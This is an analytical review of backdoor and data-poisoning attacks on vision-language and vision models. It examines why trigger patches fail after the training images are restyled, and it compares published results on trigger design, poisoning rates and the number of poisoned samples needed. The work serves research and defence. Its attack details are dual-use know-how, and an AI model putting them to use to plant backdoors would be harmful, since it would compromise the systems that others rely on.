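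| Attack | Expressionism: OpenFlamingo | Expressionism: Otter | Expressionism: BLIP-2 | Realism: OpenFlamingo | Realism: Otter | Realism: BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Blended | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| DualKey | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

Otter's scores are almost the same as OpenFlamingo's, which suggests that the result was not due to chance in one training run. But the two models are built from the same parts, so the similarity is weak evidence about other kinds of model.

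On BLIP-2 the patch scored 0.94 in one style and 0.01 in the other, a large gap whichever heading is right. Liang and colleagues describe BLIP-2 as more robust, perhaps because tuning changes fewer of its parameters. Greater robustness could explain the low scores for DualKey, but not the patch's 0.94 or the blended trigger's 0.98.

The 0.94 may not come from a working backdoor. In the 2024 version, Liang and colleagues attacked BLIP-2 without any restyling, and the quality of its captions for clean photographs varied widely between attacks. The patch had an ASR of 99.72% and a CIDEr score of 49.92. WaNet had an ASR of 99.34% but a CIDEr score of only 2.53, so its captions had almost nothing in common with those people had written. A model that answered "banana" to nearly every picture would produce figures like WaNet's. The published comparison gives no CIDEr scores for BLIP-2, so it does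 not rule out a similar breakdown after restyling.

The published averages are also unreliable, so the individual scores are better to use. The six scores for the patch average 0.27, but the paper reports 0.318. It uses 0.318 as the baseline for its main result, a gain of 36.4 percentage points in ASR-G from a modified attack. The gain is 34.5 points when calculated from the individual scores, so the conclusion still holds.

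### Damaged pictures and a model that resisted the attacks

Because all the restyled pictures came from one generator, Liang and colleagues added a smaller test with four kinds of damage from ImageNet-C. The results, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Kind of damage | Blended | LowFrequency | InputAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Motion blur | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Changed brightness | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
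| Simulated snow | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The test did not include the patch, so it cannot show whether the patch fails only on restyled pictures. It does support the finding that the blended trigger tolerates large changes to the data. Liang and colleagues do not state whether they damaged the training or the test pictures, or whether they added the trigger before or after the damage, so the damage may have altered the trigger too.

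In a separate experiment, they tried the attacks on LLaVA. No attack exceeded an ASR of 3.2%, and the patch reached 1.64%. They attribute the low rates to LLaVA having fewer trainable parameters, about 0.003 billion against 1.047 billion in OpenFlamingo, and propose limiting this number as a defence.

The evidence for this defence is weak. LLaVA also has a different and larger language model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of tunable parameters. A proper test would vary that number within one model. The 2024 version reports that the blended trigger reached 99.34% at a poisoning rate of 10%, apparently on LLaVA. If so, training so few parameters meant that the attack needed more poisoned examples, but did not prevent the attack.

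*BackdoorVLM* is further evidence that LLaVA has no special resistance to backdoors, since the blended trigger worked well on it at only about 1% poisoning. The experiments trained all the parameters of LLaVA-1.5 by default, but training almost any major component was enough to plant a backdoor. The patch mostly failed at the same poisoning rate, even without a change of style. A low ASR for a patch can therefore mean that the model never learned the backdoor, so the missing success rates on restyled pictures matter.

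### Two synthetic styles and one kind of patch

Only two styles were tested, and both came from the same generator at the same strength. Diffusion models can leave traces, such as unusually smooth surfaces, whatever the prompt. A patch of random noise might stand out more against such surfaces than against a real photograph. To separate the effect of style from that of the generator, an experimenter could run the training pictures through Stable Diffusion with a neutral prompt and see whether the patch still fails. Paintings and sketches by people would be another useful test, although their content would be harder to match.

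The main model is also small and old, and Otter is too similar to it to count as an independent check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on traditional attacks and that newer ones might generalise differently. Each success rate is a single figure, with no range over repeated training runs. This makes smaller differences, such as the one between expressionism and realism, less certain, but it hardly matters for the gap between 7.68% and 99.20%.

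The patch was always a 16 × 16 square of noise, which has no recognisable shape or colour. A larger patch or a plain yellow square might have survived restyling better. The choice of "banana" as the target word probably matters less. Five target words, including "chair" and "weapon", gave success rates between 96.3% and 96.8% on COCO with a different trigger, apparently without restyling.

The training sets were also unusually uniform, with every picture in one artificial style. Liang and colleagues built a larger set of about 350,000 examples from several sources, including some of their own restyled pictures and rewritten texts. When 0.2% of this set, or about 700 examples, was poisoned, OpenFlamingo trained on it responded to the patch on 81.32% of COCO photographs and 64.93% of Flickr30K photographs. At 1%, it responded on 99.86% and 100%. A patch that fails after training on one restyled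 set can therefore work very well when the poisoned examples are part of a large, varied one.

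## Why the patch fails outside its training style

After tuning on restyled pictures, OpenFlamingo could still describe photographs fairly well, but in most of them the patch no longer made it mention a banana. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model ties the patch to the style in which it learned it. Their other explanation is that the patch and the rest of the picture both influence the caption, and the patch has too little influence when the model relies heavily on the scene. Both explanations could be true, and both predict a low ASR on photographs, so that result alone does not favour either.

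They also propose a general rule that a trigger survives better if it is distinctive and does not depend on a particular picture or model. This rule does not explain why the patch fails. The patch and the blended trigger are both fixed patterns, the same for every picture and model, and a solid square of noise is much more conspicuous to a viewer than a faint overlay.

### A rule that includes the style

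The first explanation has four steps:

1. In a restyled training set, every picture with the patch is also in the new style.
2. The rules "patch means banana" and "patch in an expressionist picture means banana" therefore fit the training data equally well.
3. The model learns something closer to the rule that includes the style.
4. In a photograph, the patch alone contributes too little, and the scene determines the caption.

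Style alone could not be the trigger, because the clean training pictures were also expressionist. But the patch appeared only in expressionist pictures during training, so the loss did not penalise a rule that worked only in that style. Experiments are needed to show whether the model learned such a rule.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the rule would work. Suppose the model adds up the evidence for "banana" in a score z, and mentions a banana with probability

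p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The patch adds 4 to z, the combination of patch and training style adds 5, and the scene subtracts 6 because it supports an ordinary caption. In the training style, z = 4 + 5 − 6 = 3, which gives a probability of 95%. In another style, the 5 is absent, so z = 4 − 6 = −2 and the probability is 12%. Without the patch, z is −6 in either style and the probability is 0.2%, so the model behaves normally on clean pictures.

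Training in one style determines only the total of 9 from the patch and the combination. It does not determine how the model divides that total:

| From the patch alone | From patch and style together | Probability in the training style | Probability in another style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 5 | 95% | 12% |
| 0 | 9 | 95% | 0.2% |

In the simplest form of the competition explanation, the same fall to 12% can happen without any link between patch and style. For example, the patch might contribute 9 everywhere, while the scene contributes −6 in an expressionist picture and −11 in a photograph, perhaps because the model recognises photographed scenes more easily. Then z again falls from 3 to −2.

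The model may link the patch to its training style because the image tokens that the patch touches usually also contain some of the surrounding picture. The layers after CLIP's frozen encoder had to learn which tokens meant "banana". If they learned to recognise noise mixed with expressionist brushwork, they might not recognise the same noise mixed with photographed grass. Liang and colleagues did not test this.

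A simpler experiment shows that a model's response to a patch can depend on which images carried the patch in training. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. This figure rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data.

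Their explanation is that the patch and the digits 0 to 4 always appeared together in the poisoned data, so the network could associate the false label with the digits. The clean digits prevented this and led the network to associate the label with the patch instead. The expressionist training set already contained clean expressionist pictures, so OpenFlamingo could not have learned to respond to the style alone. It could still have learned to respond to the patch only in that style, because preventing this would require training pictures with the patch in another style.

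### Mixing photographs back in

Liang and colleagues trained OpenFlamingo on mixtures of restyled and original pictures to test the effect of other styles. The table gives the patch's attack success rate on ordinary photographs.

| Restyled share of training set | Expressionism, COCO | Expressionism, Flickr30K | Realism, COCO | Realism, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.52% | 100.00% | 99.52% | 100.00% |
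| 20% | 99.52% | 99.70% | 99.50% | 99.90% |
| 60% | 99.22% | 100.00% | 93.76% | 98.90% |
| 80% | 98.58% | 99.80% | 91.30% | 98.10% |
| 90% | 92.63% | 96.60% | 85.96% | 89.50% |
| 98% | 87.56% | 98.30% | 44.50% | 68.10% |
| 100% | 7.68% | 12.60% | 14.32% | 22.50% |

Raising the share of expressionist pictures in the mixture from 0% to 98% lowered the ASR on COCO by 12 percentage points. Removing the last 2% of originals lowered it by another 80 points. With realism, the decline began earlier, and the last step lowered the ASR by 30 points. Caption quality did not collapse in this way. Removing the last originals from the expressionist mixture lowered the CIDEr score on COCO from 85.38 to 82.98, which is similar to the difference between the 80% and 90% mixtures.

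The first explanation fits this pattern if some of the originals had the patch. In the toy example, the model fits expressionist pictures equally well however it divides the total of 9, so those pictures do not counteract a change in the division. Even a few photographs with the patch could therefore shift credit from the combination to the patch alone.

The LowFrequency trigger also depends on the last few original images. Its ASR on COCO fell from 66.90% to 1.00% when the realist share rose from 98% to 100%, so an explanation that applies only to small patches cannot be complete. WaNet's ASR had already fallen to 11.40% with 80% expressionist pictures, while the blended trigger's ASR stayed above 96% in every mixture.

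No simple effect of style would explain DualKey's results. Its ASR on COCO was 76.72% with no expressionist pictures, 1.20% with 20% and 99.34% with 98%. This suggests training runs can differ greatly even when the set-up changes little. The patch's final drop appears with both styles, so it is probably real, but the difference between 87.56% and 44.50% at the 98% mixture could be partly chance.

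### Whether a few poisoned photographs are enough

The model may instead have learned an ordinary backdoor from the poisoned originals in each mixture, without help from the restyled pictures. In a set of 10,000 examples, 2% originals would be 200 photographs, and at 5% poisoning about 10 of them would have the patch. The actual set was probably about twice as large, since Liang and colleagues generated 40,000 answers to make two rewritten versions of it, which would mean about 20 poisoned photographs.

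These numbers assume that Liang and colleagues poisoned the photographs and the restyled pictures at the same rate, though they do not say whether they did. They call the original data set "unmodified", which could mean that its pictures had no patch or only that nobody had restyled them.

If only the restyled pictures had the patch, at a rate of 5%, the mixture with 20% expressionist pictures would have had an overall poisoning rate of 1% and no patched photographs. Yet the patch worked on 99.52% of COCO photographs in that test, compared with only 75.22% when the poisoned pictures were photographs and the rate was 1%. It would be odd for the model to learn the backdoor better from pictures in the wrong style than from photographs. More likely, some photographs had the patch, or the restyled pictures had it at a higher rate that kept the overall rate at 5%.

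Earlier results from Liang and colleagues allow a direct check if the poisoning was uniform. In that case, at 5% poisoning, a mixture with 2% original pictures contains poisoned originals equal to 0.1% of the whole set. Liang and colleagues had also trained OpenFlamingo on original pictures alone at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, which correspond to mixtures with 2%, 10% and 20% originals.

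| Originals in the mixture | Poisoned photographs, as a share of the whole set | ASR when these are the only poisoned pictures | ASR of expressionist mixture | ASR of realist mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.66% | 87.56% | 44.50% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 24.12% | 92.63% | 85.96% |
| 20% | 1% | 75.22% | 98.58% | 91.30% |

On COCO, about 20 poisoned photographs alone had no visible effect, and about 1,000 poisoned expressionist pictures alone gave 7.68%. Combining nearly the same pictures gave 87.56%. The model may have learned from the restyled pictures to detect the patch and mention a banana, and from the photographs to do so outside the training style.

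The check doesn't account for the share of poisoned pictures within each style. The patch was on 5% of the photographs in the mixture but 0.1% of those in the set made only of originals. If a backdoor depends on this share, 20 poisoned pictures could create one in the mixture but not in the other set.

Research on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text, while 100 documents were too few. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a model that uses software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half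 of the data.

The thresholds in these studies do not transfer to pictures, but the image results follow the same pattern. Assuming a training set of 20,000, the three rates in the table above correspond to about 20, 100 and 200 poisoned photographs, and the ASR rose steeply between them. In the larger set of 350,000 from several sources, Liang and colleagues reached an ASR of 81.32% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. That rate amounts to about 700 poisoned pictures, 35 times as many as the 20 photographs, so the result supports the rival reading less than it seems to. The paper's headline figure of over 97% at 0.2% applies to the blended trigger and one of their modified attacks, while the plain patch needed 0.5%, or about 1,750 pictures, to reach 97.48%.

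Variety in the larger set may also have kept the model from associating the patch with one style. However, many of the 700 poisoned pictures were presumably ordinary, and there may have been enough of them to teach the model the backdoor directly.

If Liang and colleagues poisoned none of the photographs, the first explanation is hard to defend. The model would have learned to respond to the patch in photographs without ever seeing one there, and training on clean photographs does not penalize a rule limited to expressionist pictures. Clean photographs might have helped in another way, for instance by keeping the tuned layers accurate on photographs in general. Interpreting the mixing experiment therefore requires knowing how the poisoned images were divided between the styles.

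### Distance between styles

Liang and colleagues say the patch does worse in realist mixtures because realism is further from the original pictures. As evidence, they compare its scores on COCO, which were 85.96% with 90% realist pictures and 87.56% with 98% expressionist pictures. A 1.6-point gap, with one training run each, is too small to support their explanation, although the gap on Flickr30K is nearly 9 points.

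Their distance measure hardly distinguishes the two styles. The two largest of its six values, evidently those for the restyled sets, are 0.604 and 0.597. A difference of 0.007 is a weak explanation for why the patch did twice as well in one mixture as in another.

Realism gave the lower ASR on COCO at every mixture from 60% to 98%, but the higher one at 100%. This reversal also counts against the idea that greater distance makes the patch fail more often, because that effect should be clearest when no originals remain.

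A distance calculated only from images and text also cannot explain differences between models, such as BLIP-2's very different scores for the patch in the two styles. A useful measure would have to include the model, for example by comparing how its encoder represents the tokens around the patch in each style.

### Competition between trigger and scene

The second explanation does not require any link between patch and style. Liang and colleagues argue that a trigger generalises better when the model relies less on the rest of the picture. Part of their evidence comes from heat maps, in which the model seemed to respond less to the patch than to other regions.

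The authors used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched their texts in clean and poisoned pairs, then calculated how those scores changed when a language model rewrote the answers. For InputAware, DualKey and WaNet, the clean pairs lost more than the poisoned pairs, by totals of 94.15, 28.82 and 15.75. For StyleBkd, whose trigger is a question rewritten in a Shakespearean style, the total was −269.22. The first three attacks did well with rewritten answers and StyleBkd did badly, so the authors conclude that an attack succeeds when the data favours the trigger over the clean content.

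This is weak evidence about the patch. The experiment changed the answers but not the image style, and it included neither the patch nor the blended trigger. The scores came from ordinary CLIP, so they measure how well the pictures and texts match, not what the backdoored model relied on. They are also small. The totals cover about 20,000 examples, so the figure for InputAware is less than 0.005 per example. Finally, the authors chose these four attacks because their results stood out, and four cases selected that way cannot establish a general relationship.

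They also suggest that the blended trigger succeeds by suppressing the clean parts of the picture. But at an opacity of 0.2 it reduces the picture's contrast by only a fifth, which usually leaves the scene easy to recognise. It is at least as plausible that the trigger succeeds because it is present in every token.

### What the modified attack can and cannot show

Liang and colleagues used their two explanations to design a modified patch attack. They report that it raised the mean ASR-G from 0.318 to 0.682, and the gain remains large with corrected averages.

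The modified attack differed from the original in its pattern, how much of the picture it covered, and its placement over regions that matter to the normal caption. In the toy example, the plain patch scores −2 outside its training style. Covering part of the scene might weaken the scene's contribution from −6 to −3 and raise the score to 1, a probability of 73%, which would support the idea of competition. A larger or more recognisable trigger might instead raise the patch's own contribution from 4 to 7, which would give the same score without changing the scene's influence and so would not support that idea.

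In the 2024 version, Liang and colleagues designed a trigger to resemble a banana, and the published version uses a similar colour and shape. An attack counted as successful when the caption mentioned a banana, but a model might mention one just because the trigger looks like one. They do not report testing the triggered pictures on a model without a backdoor, which could have checked this.

The modified trigger was also easier to learn. In the large, varied training set, it reached 95.32% on COCO at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, compared with 81.32% for the plain patch. At 0.5%, the two were nearly equal, at 97.50% and 97.48%. Some of the gain after restyling may therefore come from a backdoor that was stronger from the start.

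The results also differ between models. The modified attack raised the scores on OpenFlamingo and Otter from below 0.2 to about 0.8 in both styles. On BLIP-2, it raised the score from 0.01 to 0.26 in one style but scored only 0.21 in the other, where the plain patch had scored 0.94. The 0.94 may reflect a damaged model instead of a working backdoor, but even without that score, the BLIP-2 results offer little support for the modified design.

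An experimenter would have to make the changes one at a time to find out which one mattered. Abad and colleagues did this for image classifiers, treating trigger size, position, colour and poisoning rate as separate factors.

### Shortcuts, texture and shape

When a model ties a patch to a style, its behaviour resembles a more general problem called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that works in its training data but fails elsewhere. For example, a model might recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on. A backdoor is also a kind of shortcut, which an attacker deliberately trains into the model.

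*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) turns this into a defence. During training, a separate branch of the network learns the shortcut so that the main network does not. This reduced the ASR to nearly 0% in most tests, and the branch learned the backdoor faster when there was more poisoned data. The result supports the view that models learn backdoors through easy cues, but it does not show whether those cues include the image style.

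Restyling a picture changes its texture but mostly preserves the outlines of objects. In an influential 2018 experiment, researchers tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to identify the object by its texture, while people identified it by its shape. If image models depend mainly on texture, a backdoor would plausibly depend on style.

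Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged that conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. In the earlier pictures, the borrowed texture was a stronger cue because it also filled the background and carried some colour and shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each model kept. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained by modern methods kept 62%.

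The two methods measure different things, since a model may follow texture when it conflicts with shape but still perform well when texture is removed. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again used conflicting pictures and found that standard vision encoders mostly followed texture, while encoders trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape. Burgert and colleagues likewise found that models trained on pictures with text came closest to human behaviour.

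CLIP, the encoder in OpenFlamingo, belongs to this group. Its training may help explain why caption quality survived restyling much better than the patch did. A boat keeps its outline in an expressionist picture, so the encoder can still recognise it. The patch was random noise with no shape except its square border, so the model had to identify it mainly by fine texture. A change in the surrounding texture could then affect the patch more than the boat. This would fit both explanations, since the evidence for the patch would weaken while the evidence for the scene stayed strong.

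This inference is tentative. Earlier work that Burgert and colleagues cite found that neither a texture bias nor a shape bias reliably predicts how well a model generalises. *Lilith* (2026) also states that the conditions under which backdoors generalise to new triggers are not well understood.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better mixing experiment would control which pictures have the patch. Each training set would contain 98% expressionist pictures and 2% photographs, as in the original experiment, but the poisoned pictures would be only expressionist, only photographs, or both. The number of poisoned photographs would be the same in every set that has them, and so would the number of poisoned expressionist pictures. The table shows the ASR each account predicts for photographs.

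| Poisoned pictures | The patch is tied to the style | A few poisoned photographs are enough | The model only needs to see some photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressionist only | Low | Low | High |
| Photographs only | Low | High | Low |
| Both | High | High | High |

The experimenter should also test the patch on expressionist pictures to confirm that each model learned the backdoor. Each training set would need several runs, because in *SilentCall*, when the number of poisoned examples was close to the minimum, a run's random starting point determined whether the backdoor formed.

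This experiment would not show whether the patch fails because the model has linked it to one style or because the scene competes with it. If photographed scenes influence the model more strongly towards an ordinary caption, poisoned photographs could teach it to give the patch more weight, and the results would match the "tied to the style" column even without such a link.

A second test could separate the two explanations without further training. It would use the model trained only on expressionist pictures and show it photographs containing the patch. In one version, a narrow expressionist border surrounds the patch and the rest of the photograph is unchanged. In the other, the photograph is unchanged near the patch, but plain grey replaces the scene further away. If the border restores the backdoor, the patch depends on the style around it. If the grey restores it, the scene was outweighing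 the patch. Testing the same altered photographs without the patch would show whether the border or the grey alone makes the model mention a banana.

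## Triggers that survive a change of style or setting

The noise patch mostly stopped working on OpenFlamingo once the style changed, but other backdoors have kept working on pictures very different from those used to plant them. In *BadCLIP*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor using photographs and tried it on sketches and other artwork, a test that Liang and colleagues did not run. The backdoor worked on 99.70% of the sketches.

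Other studies changed the source of the photographs, the model's task, or the weather and lighting. Some visible triggers kept working well after these changes, but a trigger that works in the rain may still fail on a painting. The attackers also had different amounts of control over training.

### From photographs to sketches

To classify pictures with CLIP, users usually put each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt learning adapts CLIP to a new task by replacing the words "a photo of a" with numbers that training adjusts, while CLIP's weights stay frozen. Bai and colleagues assume that a customer buys prompt learning as a service from the attacker, who therefore controls the whole process. The attacker needs only 16 photographs per class.

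In their version, a small network h produces a new set of these numbers for every picture. The score of class i for a picture x is

score_i(x) = sim( f(x), g(h(x), c_i) )

where f is the image encoder, g the text encoder, c_i the name of the class, and sim a measure of how similar two encodings are. The class with the highest score wins. The trigger is a pattern of noise that the attacker adds to the whole picture. Because x appears twice in the formula, the noise changes both sides of the comparison. It shifts the encoding of the picture and also the encoding of the attacker's class name, and training brings the two closer together.

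Training adjusts the noise along with the network, but the noise can change each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels, presumably out of 255, so it is practically invisible. Every training picture counts once with the noise and once without it, which amounts to a poisoning rate of 50%.

Bai and colleagues planted the backdoor with ImageNet photographs and then tested it on four other collections:

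| Test pictures | What changed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 70.77% | 99.93% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs of the same classes | 63.93% | 100% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that mislead a standard network | 49.67% | 100% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Style | 48.47% | 99.70% |
| ImageNet-R | Style and, in part, the kind of object | 75.33% | 99.97% |

Only the last two collections change the image style. On sketches, the model's accuracy was 22 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, but the ASR was only 0.23 points lower. (Accuracy on ImageNet-R is high probably because it has 200 classes instead of 1,000.) The model cannot have put many clean sketches in the attacker's class, since its accuracy on them was within 0.3 points of that of a similar model without a backdoor. The trigger stayed the same because the attacker adds the same noise to a finished sketch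 as to a photograph. These results are strong evidence that a backdoor can survive a change of style.

It does not show that a yellow square would survive, because the noise covers the whole picture, training optimised that noise for this particular model, and the attacker chose how the model was adapted.

### The same kind of noise can fail

In another experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the noise trigger but used the same prompts for every picture, so the noise could change only the picture's encoding. Averaged over 11 data sets, the attack success rate was 95.31% on the classes used in training and 2.21% on other classes from the same data sets. With prompts that depended on the picture, it was 99.02% on those other classes.

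Even an optimised trigger that covers the whole picture can therefore fail almost completely when the subject changes. Bai and colleagues explain that picture encodings shift between settings, but that the encoding of the attacker's class name can shift with the trigger if the prompts depend on the trigger. The comparison used new classes rather than sketches, so fixed prompts might have done better or worse after a change of style.

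They also tested BadEncoder, an older attack that retrains CLIP's whole image encoder and uses a square patch as its trigger. The user then trains a classifier on STL10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. When the attacker planted the backdoor with 5,000 STL10 pictures, the ASR was 92.47%. With 5,000 photographs of house numbers instead, it was 11.45%, close to the 10% expected from a trigger with no effect. Clean accuracy fell only from 94.74% to 91.33%.

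This resembles the result on OpenFlamingo, where the patch stopped working while ordinary performance held up, but here the subject changed rather than the style. The attack also had close to the minimum amount of data it needed. With 1,000 STL10 pictures and no change of subject, the attack success rate was only 17.39%. More photographs of house numbers might have given a better result.

### A patch learned from other photographs

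A small patch can also survive a change of data set. In the experiments in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker has a finished vision-language model but not its original training data. The attacker trains the model further on 3,000 pairs of pictures and texts from another public collection, plus a poisoned copy of each pair, which makes the poisoning rate 50%. Each poisoned copy has a 20 × 20 square of noise at a random position in the picture and the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" in the text. An attack succeeds when this phrase appears in the model's output.

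"Out-of-distribution" here means a different data set, and the image style hardly changes. For captioning, Lyu and colleagues planted the backdoor with Flickr8k and tested it on COCO, or planted it with COCO and tested it on Flickr8k and Flickr30K. All three data sets consist of captioned photographs. For question answering, they moved between OK-VQA and VQAv2, which both take their photographs from COCO.

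They compared their method, which adds extra terms to the loss, with simpler attacks, including one that used a plain white square in the bottom right corner and another that used a randomly placed patch. Each table cell gives the share of captions containing the attacker's phrase, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Planted with, tested on | Full method | White square | Randomly placed patch |
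|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Flickr8k | 99.9% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 0.0% |
| COCO, Flickr30K | 99.7% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.1% | 99.6% / 0.1% |
| Flickr8k, COCO | 99.8% / 0.0% | 99.2% / 32.8% | 91.5% / 69.4% |

The white square worked about as often as the full method, so the extra loss terms do not explain why the patch worked on new photographs, though they did help on clean pictures. On COCO, the model attacked with the randomly placed patch produced the phrase for 69.4% of clean photographs, so adding the patch raised the rate by only 22 percentage points.

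These results strengthen the case that the OpenFlamingo patch failed because of restyling. Lyu and colleagues still measured an ASR of 99.9% on Flickr8k when they used 1,000 poisoned pairs instead of 3,000. Liang and colleagues probably used about as many poisoned pictures in each restyled set, so the number of poisoned pictures alone is unlikely to explain their low ASRs. The poisoning rate might explain them, since it was 5% in their experiment and 50% in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. The attacked models also differ, and Lyu and colleagues apparently tuned each model on clean pictures from the test collection before planting the backdoor.

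### Separating the trigger from its background

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, changed the model's task. They planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, and then built an object detector on top of it. A detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds. They froze the classifier's weights and trained only the new layers, using clean detection data. The attack succeeded when the detector drew a box labelled "banana" around the trigger. Both tasks used photographs, so the style did not change.

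Ordinary triggers rarely worked on the detector. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a plain patch controlled the classifier on 99.99% of pictures but the detector on only 0.03%. A blended trigger reached 9.37% on the detector. But a pattern spread over the whole picture gives a detector no obvious object to put a box around, so this result is weak evidence about how well blended triggers work after a change of style. The new attack reached 88.20% at a poisoning rate of only 0.1%, and 99.00% on a detector for COCO photographs. In most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues assume the attacker can only poison the training data.

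Their explanation is close to the first explanation for the failure on OpenFlamingo. A model that always sees the patch on top of a photograph learns to connect the label with the patch and background together, and its link to the patch alone stays weak. They therefore put the trigger on blank pictures during training. To test whether this mattered, they trained models with the same trigger on different backgrounds:

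| Background in training | ASR on the detector |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 20.35% |
| Grey | 66.21% |
| Black | 70.21% |
| White | 88.20% |

Only the background differed, so this is good evidence that the context in training affects whether a trigger carries over. ImageNet photographs gave the lowest ASR even though they are far more varied than blank pictures, so more varied contexts did not always help. This may be because a photograph contains other things the model can connect with the label, while a blank picture has only the patch.

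The trigger's pattern also mattered. It had the texture of the attacker's target class, and even with photographs as the background it did far better than a plain patch, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.01% at the same poisoning rate. For a zebra target, the ASR rose from 14.80% when the texture came from 5 zebra pictures to 91.40% when it came from 40.

A trigger that looks like a banana might fool a detector without any backdoor. In a test with a larger transformer, the clean model's detector drew the false box in 0.70% of cases and the backdoored model's in 52.90%, so the resemblance alone was not enough to fool the detector reliably. But the same results list an attack success rate of 100% for the clean model as a classifier. Either this is a misprint or the trigger looks enough like a banana to fool a classifier without a backdoor.

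The backdoor survived partly because the classifier stayed frozen. When Liu and colleagues also trained its later layers on clean detection data, the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 20% after six passes through the data. The patch was also large, at 80 × 80 pixels, and a 40 × 40 patch reached an ASR of only 42.10%.

### Real objects on faces

Physical tests show how well triggers work when viewpoint and lighting change. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing seven kinds of object, indoors and outdoors. The attacker could only poison the training data, and poisoned 25% of the pictures in it. On one standard network, six of the objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and coloured dots, had attack success rates between 98% and 100%, while earrings reached 69%.

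The weak result for earrings came from their position. When Wenger and colleagues edited the earrings onto the middle of the face, the ASR rose to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered the ASR from 99% to 81%, and moving a bandana off the face lowered it from 98% to 72%. They trained new models for each position, so these figures measure how well a model can learn a trigger in that position, not how well the trigger works if someone moves it after training.

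The training and test photographs came from the same collection and showed the same people, taken with the same phone. The high rates therefore show only that a visible trigger can work across the settings it was trained in. In one experiment that did change the trigger's appearance, models trained on digitally pasted sunglasses and bandanas responded about as well to people wearing real ones.

### Roads in sun, shadow, rain and snow

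*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) gives a closer comparison between a plain patch and a varied one. Lane detection models find lane markings in pictures from a car's camera. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training pictures to make the model report lanes 60 pixels from their true position. One trigger was a white 30 × 30 square, always in the bottom right corner. The other was a scatter of brown pixels that resembled mud and varied in shape and position. Each covered 900 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture. The table shows the ASR for two detection models.

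| Condition | LaneATT, square | LaneATT, mud | RESA, square | RESA, mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.88% | 94.43% | 95.69% | 96.37% |
| Sunlight | 76.82% | 92.03% | 61.85% | 95.88% |
| Shadow | 52.29% | 94.07% | 64.79% | 96.36% |
| Rain | 81.47% | 93.78% | 94.27% | 96.21% |
| Snow | 71.39% | 92.42% | 89.79% | 96.01% |

The ASR here is the share of lane points the model puts near the attacker's chosen positions, and a failed attack seems to score about 53%. On a third model, the square scored between 52.6% and 52.9% in every condition, including unchanged pictures, so that model evidently never learned the backdoor. By this standard, the square no longer affected LaneATT in shadow, but it worked almost as well on RESA in rain as on unchanged pictures. How much less effective a plain patch becomes thus depends on the model as well as the weather.

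The mud trigger's training included all four conditions, so none of the weather was unfamiliar. When Zhang and colleagues left out the step that builds weather and lighting into the training triggers, the average ASR across these conditions fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. On LaneATT, it fell from 93.07% to 83.12%. Variety in training therefore helped, but most of the effect remained without it. A brown patch with a fixed shape and position averaged 79.33% on the same model. Sunlight and shadow can also change the trigger's pixels, so some of these losses may come from trigger shift rather than from the new context.

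Zhang and colleagues put mud stickers on a model road and drove a small robot along it 20 times under each of three combinations of camera angle and lighting. The robot left its lane in 90% to 95% of runs with the stickers and in 5% to 10% without them. The effect is convincing, but the test used only one straight stretch of indoor road.

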